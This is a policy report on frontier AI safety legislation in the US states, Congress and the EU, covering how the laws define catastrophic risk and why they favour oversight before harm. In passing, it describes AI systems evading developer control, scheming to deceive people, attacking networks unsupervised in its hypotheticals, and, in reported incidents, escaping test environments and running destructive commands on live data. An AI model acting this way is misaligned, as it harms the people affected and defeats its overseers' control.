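# Designing oversight for the most capable AI systems in national and state legislation

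## What frontier AI bills are and which ones exist

Frontier AI bills set safety duties for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their sponsors mostly justify them by citing *catastrophic risk*, the chance that such a model contributes to mass death or very large damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. As of December 2026, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such a law, and the European Union has comparable rules in its much broader AI Act. Members of the United States Congress have proposed several frontier AI bills, but Congress has passed none.

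### Models, compute and weights

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called *model weights*. The weights start out close to random. The developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make the output slightly better. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that this process takes. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards with a little more training, so the laws treat theft of the weights as a serious matter.

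Most of the American texts set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. Fifty thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take a little over three weeks to reach that total if they ran continuously. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill, is typical. It defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to.

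The laws usually place the heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which they define by revenue or spending. An earlier federal draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected that threshold to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others.

Although hundreds of millions of people use AI, frontier AI bills regulate only a few companies, partly because these developers decide what to train, which tests to run and whether to release the result. A hospital that uses a model did not choose its training data, cannot inspect its weights and has little means of discovering that the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The narrow scope also limits paperwork. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight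 of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the act, defended it as covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and sparing smaller firms the paperwork. Other laws mostly deal with harms such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms a child. The weakness of relying on compute to decide which models to cover is that it measures the size of the training effort and only indirectly the danger of the resulting model, an objection that helped defeat the first of these bills.

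### The main regulatory tools

Most of these laws centre on the *safety framework* (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"), a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. Much of the plan concerns *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer, a government or an outside body may run them.

*Reporting* takes two forms. A developer publishes a *transparency report* with each new model, covering the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. It must also notify a government office of any *critical safety incident*, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model.

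The word *audit* covers two different checks by outsiders. In a *compliance audit*, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak plan can pass by following it. In an *adequacy assessment*, an outsider judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private bodies called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) to make that judgement.

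*Licensing* means that a developer may not begin an activity until an authority has approved it, as with a new medicine. None of the three state laws requires this. New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating in the state, but this is registration rather than licensing because the regulator does not rule on whether the model is safe. An *emergency order* is a government order that suspends or restricts a model already in development or use.

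*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt with a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or with a ceiling, which does not.

### From a veto in California to audits in Illinois

The history begins with California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the means to shut a model down, submit to yearly audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous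 and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. SB 53 still selects models by compute, which was his stated objection to SB 1047, and it keeps the same 10^26 threshold. The large change was in developers' duties. They must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the law does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. His stated objection therefore cannot fully explain why SB 1047 failed, and the bill's heavier duties probably mattered a good deal.

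New York also cut back its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the yearly compliance audit, the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%. Much of what remains closely follows California's SB 53, but New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours against California's 15 days, and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

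Illinois then restored the audit requirement with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. It is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor do not begin until January 1, 2028. None of these three laws will therefore require an outside audit of a frontier developer in 2027.

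Two California measures from September 2026 are about those who check AI systems. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. The failure of SB 1047 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act fit that finding. Utah's HB 286 fits it less well, and suggests that a modest bill can still fail when the White House objects to state rules as such. The bill called for a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, a right for whistleblowers to sue, and a child protection plan for large chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*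 (2026), the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

The European Union instead regulates general-purpose models through one chapter of its AI Act, which covers many uses of AI. All providers of these models must supply some documentation. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, pose "systemic risk." Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

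### Proposals in Congress

Federal activity began as an effort to stop states from regulating AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces this sequence. Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed federal safety rules that vary widely in strength.

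- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make participation in a testing programme at the Department of Energy a condition of releasing an advanced model.
- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 4, 2026 by Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), joined safety frameworks and audits to a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies build models.
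- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the same two members introduced on July 23, 2026, would add compliance audits, adequacy assessments by IVOs and federal emergency orders to the disclosure duties that the states already impose.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would oblige developers of advanced systems to keep a working means of shutting them down.
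- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, and would ban outright any AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity.
- Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a draft bill of its own, which has no legislative standing unless a member of Congress introduces it.

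*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into separate bills. Eleven of those bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

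Other members have published outlines without introducing bills. The most far-reaching is Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which would license AI companies on the model of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

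### Where the laws and bills stand in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Date in force | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | None | Safety protocol, audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and registration |
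| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Yearly independent compliance audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Law | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025, not enacted | None | Federal testing before release |
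| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, split into separate bills | None | Frameworks and audits with three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; rewrite under way | None | Audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23, 2026, not enacted | None | Capability to shut systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Introduced September 23 and 24, 2026; referred to committees | None | Pause on advanced development, ban on superintelligence |

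The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects of every federal bill in the table. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act was already changing before that deadline. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that would set a minimum standard and let state laws that protect the public more strongly survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new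 version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. At the end of November she had not released the full text, so the July bill remains the only complete version, and it is unknown exactly which state laws would survive.

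House Democrats have the majority to pass such a bill on their own, but most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the party holds, and President Trump could veto it. To override a veto, Democrats would need about thirty Republican votes in the House and eleven in the Senate. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Bills based on reporting and audits therefore look more likely to pass than bills requiring a pause or a licence, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope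 and timing of any federal law as uncertain under divided government.

Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships in the same elections, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

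## How the bills define catastrophic risk

Most duties in the American frontier AI laws and bills depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. Safety frameworks, large developers' risk assessments and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders all deal with this risk. Most of these duties do not cover kinds of serious harm that the definition leaves out.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Section 2(6) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sets several conditions, all of which a risk must meet to count as catastrophic.

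The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, so it can apply before any harm has occurred. *Foreseeable* excludes dangers that a competent developer could not have anticipated, and *material* excludes trivial ones. The bill does not specify a probability for either word. If tests suggested a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model would help kill a thousand people, the developer, and perhaps later a court, would have to judge whether that risk was material.

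The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers models that the company uses only internally, and even unused models stored on a server, since a thief could copy their weights. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. If a terrorist group could not stabilise a nerve agent until a model solved the problem, the model contributed materially, even though people built and released the weapon. A model that only translated the group's list of supplies probably did not contribute materially.

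The harm must pass one of two thresholds: at least 51 people killed or seriously injured, or damage to property and loss of property worth over $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries are enough. Harm to people and harm to property are not combined, so an event with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the figures as "50+" and "$1B+", but under the bill's wording exactly 50 victims would not be enough. All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase that is not in the bill's list of definitions.

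Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- helping someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with "assistance that is not publicly available";
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
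- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out most accidents. Suppose an unsupervised model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. Nobody sought a weapon, the model did not attack a computer or evade control, and a human operator who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. On a plain reading, the risk of such an accident is not catastrophic under the bill, even though the death toll is above the threshold.

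The definition also explicitly excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook but not a rival company's chatbot. It excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which would include a lawful military cyber operation but not a foreign state's attack. It also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

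Section 2(18) separately defines *property* to include intangible property, which would normally cover things such as data, but to exclude lost share value ("the loss of value of equity"). This is probably because share prices fall for many reasons, and counting a fall that reflects destroyed assets would count the same damage twice.

The rule on public information may have a loophole. The exclusion requires a source other than a foundation model, but the condition on weapons assistance refers only to help that is "not publicly available". If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same help to anyone, a developer could argue that the help was publicly available, so its own model posed no catastrophic risk of this kind. A court might reject this argument because it would make the exclusion's limit on sources pointless, but if the court accepted it, each dangerous release would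 weaken the duties on the next developer.

### How the other definitions compare

The three state laws share one definition, and the FRONTIER Act borrows most of it. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the same thresholds, single-incident rule and exclusions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording, including the rule on lost equity, which both states put in a separate section. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also follows California's, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls it "virtually identical" to the other two.

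For weapons, the state laws cover only "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, does not require the assistance to be expert-level, and it also covers cyber weapons. That addition matters because the state laws otherwise cover a cyberattack only when it happens without meaningful human oversight. The California legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the state's definition mostly excludes hacking by a person with a model's help.

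California's vetoed SB 1047 defined its equivalent term, *critical harm*, more broadly. It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds applied to harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The chemical plant accident might have qualified if a human operator who acted the same way would have been grossly negligent. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Its analysis was mainly about the lighter duties, but SB 53's definition was narrower too.

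Anthropic's draft bill is even narrower, at least in the risks that would let the government stop a model. The draft is private, so its contents are known mainly from a Politico report of October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays that report, the thresholds are the familiar 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June has four categories of "Enumerated Risk", so the company would have developers test for more risks than the government could act on. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, and its shorter list of weapons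 is one way in which it is weaker.

| Law or bill | Term | Minimum harm | What the harm must involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
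| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Same | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | Weapons of the same four kinds; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes under limited oversight; comparable grave harms |
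| Anthropic's draft, power to block a model | Imminent enumerated risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading the developer's control |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Adverse AI incident | None | Loss of control; weaponization by foreign adversaries; threats to critical infrastructure; scheming; erosion of civil liberties or competition |
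| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market | Effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale |

Unlike the others, the last two definitions in the table name kinds of harm without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would test how likely a model is to cause an *adverse AI incident*. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the term includes "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims, as well as serious damage to civil liberties and competition. A model could therefore cause an adverse incident without injuring anyone.

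Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the models. In practice, the European approach is closer to the American one than this wording suggests. The Act's voluntary code of practice names four risks that signatories must always assess, and three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control) resemble those on the American list. The fourth, harmful manipulation of people, is not on the American list.

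### A cyberattack worked through the definition

Suppose a frontier model, with nobody supervising it, breaks into a hospital company's network and destroys records and equipment worth $300 million in total. Investors sell the company's shares, which lose $1.4 billion in value.

The attack did not cause a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it, because the losses that count fall short of the bill's $1 billion threshold. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, the model plainly contributed to the harm, and there was one incident. But $1.4 billion of the $1.7 billion total loss came from the fall in the share price, which the bill excludes as a loss of equity value. Only the remaining $300 million counts.

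An incident that falls below the damage threshold may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the damage stopped at $300 million only because an engineer happened to unplug the backup servers in time, the same model could foreseeably cause far more damage at another company. The definition concerns what might happen, so a developer could not treat the limited damage as proof that its model was safe.

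Now suppose the model attacks a second hospital company a week later, through the same software flaw, and destroys another $800 million of property. The two attacks together cause $1.1 billion of damage, which passes the threshold only if they count as a single incident. The bill does not specify whether a shared flaw, a shared target list or a short gap between attacks is enough to make them one incident, so the company's lawyers would argue for two incidents and the government's for one. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by referring to a "series of cyberattacks".

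If the single attack described earlier shut down emergency rooms and 49 patients died as a result, the harm would still be below both thresholds. It would qualify with 51 deaths, or with 49 deaths and two serious injuries, whatever the property damage. Such a sharp line looks arbitrary after the event, but it matters less beforehand because nobody can predict that an attack on hospitals would kill 49 people rather than 51. A developer whose estimates ran from 10 deaths to 200 would have to treat the upper part of that range as a possible catastrophic risk.

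In the final variation, the attack still causes 51 deaths, but a criminal operates the model, choosing the targets, following its progress and approving each step. The attack no longer counts as unsupervised conduct because there is meaningful human oversight. The model also hasn't escaped its user's control, since it is doing what the user wants. The government might argue that the model evaded its *developer's* control by ignoring a ban on hacking, but the criminal was the one who got round the ban. The attack would therefore probably fall outside the definition in the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would probably still cover it as help with a cyber weapon, if that help was not publicly available. The answer changes if the criminal only starts the model and returns the next day, because few people would call that meaningful oversight.

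### Slow harm and the case for a narrow definition

The main criticism of the American definition is that it misses harm that builds up slowly or falls on many people in small amounts. Suppose criminals use a model to write personalised scam messages and take $2,000 from each of a million people. The loss is $2 billion, but it comes from a million thefts rather than one incident. Other harms might involve no incident at all and no listed conduct by the model, for example if a model led thousands of employers to cut jobs over five years, or made it cheap for a government to track everyone who attends a protest.

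Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill partly to cover such harm. Blumenthal said it would have a federal body "scrutinizing these AI models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

The omission would also affect how an independent verification organization judges a model under the FRONTIER Act, since the standard in section 2(1) is whether the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not limit benefits the way it limits harms, so the organization could count a few minutes saved each day by a hundred million users but would not count a few dollars stolen from each of them.

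The main argument for a narrow definition is the severity of the powers attached to it. According to Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Under the American constitution, courts can strike down a law that imposes criminal penalties if it does not make clear enough what it forbids. A company can investigate whether its model could help to kill more than 50 people, but it would struggle to work out when a model was about to cause a "serious erosion" of civil liberties. A Secretary who disliked the company might find such an erosion almost anywhere. The Secretary would also have to justify an order at a hearing, where a definition with numbers and listed conduct would give the developer something specific to contest.

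The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term the framework never defines. The paper also weakens the claim that a narrow definition is precise, because it points out that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A threshold of 50 deaths is clearly worded, but developers have no standard way to find out whether a model could cross it.

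A wide definition also includes harms that are hard to trace to a single model. When a model helps people make a weapon, investigators can compare what the weapon's makers knew before and after they used the model. Unemployment, however, results from thousands of decisions by employers, who may use several companies' models and also respond to interest rates and demand, so an order against one model would be hard to justify.

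Defenders can add that other laws deal with other harms. According to its sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would leave in place generally applicable laws, state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, and laws that protect minors. This is only a partial answer. Prosecutors could charge the scammers in the earlier example, but the act would not require the developer to test whether its model was unusually good at fraud, even though the developer is best placed to find out.

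Critics of the July bill have a reason to be careful about widening its definition of catastrophic risk, because a wider definition would preempt more state law. This concern applies less to the federal floor that Trahan outlined in November.

Part of the dispute is over how high the thresholds should be. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that reporters regard 50 people and $1 billion as high standards, and that a company the bill would regulate wrote the draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed. Those incidents include test models that escaped their closed environments and coding agents that ran destructive commands on live data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches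 draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which reports that such cases have sharpened the debate over where to set the limits. The laws are supposed to prevent a billion-dollar loss, so the lack of one does not show that the thresholds are too high, but it does mean that regulators will have to infer catastrophic risk from smaller failures and from tests.

The argument for a narrow definition is strong for suspension orders and criminal penalties but much weaker for testing and disclosure, where a mistake creates some extra work for a developer but does not halt its product. Legislators need not use one definition for both. SB 53 already varies its definition slightly. Its whistleblower chapter replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so employees of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from a model below the compute threshold. A federal bill could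 likewise keep the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds for emergency orders and also require developers to test for large-scale fraud or manipulation. A testing requirement would be poorly suited to effects on employment, because they depend largely on what employers do after release, which a developer cannot observe in a test.

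## Why a catastrophe framing leads to oversight before harm

The law controls many dangerous products by making companies pay after someone gets hurt. If a company's ladders break, injured customers sue, and the cost of losing pushes the company to build better ladders. Defenders of frontier AI bills doubt that this would work for a catastrophe. Their argument has four premises:

1. A frontier model could contribute to a loss that no company could pay for, and some of the loss would be permanent.
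2. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent it.
3. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and they make money by releasing them.
4. A government that acts before the harm can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Only the first premise is about catastrophe itself. The rest are about companies, courts and regulators, and people who accept the first may still reject the other three.

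### Liability against regulation

Economists often start from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), which compares liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, with safety rules that apply in advance. The choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

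Companies usually understand their products better than regulators do, which favours liability. A company can choose its own precautions, while a poorly informed regulator may demand the wrong ones. Frontier developers know the most about their models, but their knowledge has gaps. Testers cannot try every task a general-purpose model might perform, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government also has knowledge that companies lack, including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons.

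Limits on what a developer can pay in damages favour regulation over liability, and the size of the loss matters most here. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model that could cause a $1 trillion loss, that the chance of this is 1% a year without precautions, and that each $1 billion of yearly safety spending halves that chance. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

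| Safety spending | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss to society | Spending plus society's loss | Expected loss to the developer | Spending plus developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.13 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.63 | 4.63 | 0.06 | 4.06 |

Society does best if the developer spends $3 billion, but the developer does best by spending nothing, because the first billion would reduce its expected liability by only $500 million.

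These figures are invented, and a real company would also fear losing its customers or seeing its executives prosecuted. The gap narrows as a company grows. Under *strict liability*, where the company pays for harm however careful it was, this developer would have to be worth more than $800 billion before it chose to spend the full $3 billion. Under a *negligence* rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing, $400 billion would be enough, because spending the $3 billion would free it from liability entirely. But a court can apply that rule only if it can say what proper care was, and there is little settled practice for frontier models. A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of it consists of expected future profits that a catastrophe might wipe out.

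The difficulty of suing successfully also favours regulation. If a terrorist group used a stolen model in an attack, the victims would have to identify the model, show how much it helped, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a crime committed by others. Even successful suits can come very late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the main American settlement with the tobacco companies was not reached until 1998. It cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years, but it came decades after lawsuits could have prevented most of the deaths.

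Liability is normally cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage matters less when there are few companies to inspect, and Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at about five.

On balance, the four factors support some regulation in advance. In the working paper behind the 1984 article, Shavell (1983) concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and lawsuits deter too little.

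### Matching measures to problems

"Oversight before harm" covers everything from a published report to a ban, and each measure suits a different problem.

A regulator that does not know what a model can do cannot write a sensible standard for it or recognise an emergency. Reporting and evaluations help provide that information, and evaluations also help the developer, which may not know either. Whistleblowers need protection because employees may know about a danger that the company has not reported. Under all these measures, the developer still decides whether to release a model.

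Companies with conflicts of interest need outside audits, because more disclosure helps little if the company controls what it discloses. Tobacco companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful, even though their own research confirmed that it was. A compliance audit should catch a company that ignores a good plan, but only an adequacy assessment will catch a plan that is too lenient because strict safeguards would delay a profitable release.

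Irreversible harm calls for prior approval or a power to order a model shut down, because a fine cannot undo deaths or retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An emergency order can work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off. Once the weights are public, the order comes too late, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open models.

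These measures also depend on one another. A licensing office without good evaluations would be guessing, and a regulator that receives alarming test results but has no power to act can only publish a warning.

### Why the framing does not settle how strict to be

OpenAI and Anthropic list much the same dangers but propose very different oversight. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, should evaluate each one before release. As Khan notes, CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

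People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about whether there should be a power to block a model's release. Suppose that holding a model back for three months costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and that the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 500. Someone who thinks the reduction would be 1 in 100 should support a power to block, and someone who thinks it would be 1 in 10,000 should oppose one. Whether the delay is worth it also depends on how often the tests raise false alarms, whether a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, and what the developer or the government would do with the three months.

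### Where the case for early oversight came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out most of this programme. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the idea of regulating frontier developers came partly from inside the industry.

The paper identifies three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Capabilities also spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them publicly within a week. The paper therefore recommends that regulators look at development as well as use.

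The paper proposes three kinds of mechanism. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would gain *visibility*, meaning information about what developers are building, through disclosure, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Fines or licences would make companies comply. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, and only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It suggests that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and warns that hasty rules could lock in poor standards, burden small companies and leave an inexpert regulator dependent on the firms it supervises. The three state laws have mostly adopted the visibility proposals, and none requires a licence.

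After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three California scholars for advice on what to do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which endorses no particular bill. Much of it concerns what should count as evidence when the catastrophe has not happened. The report argues that governments can rely on models, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. It borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. The dilemma is that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act.

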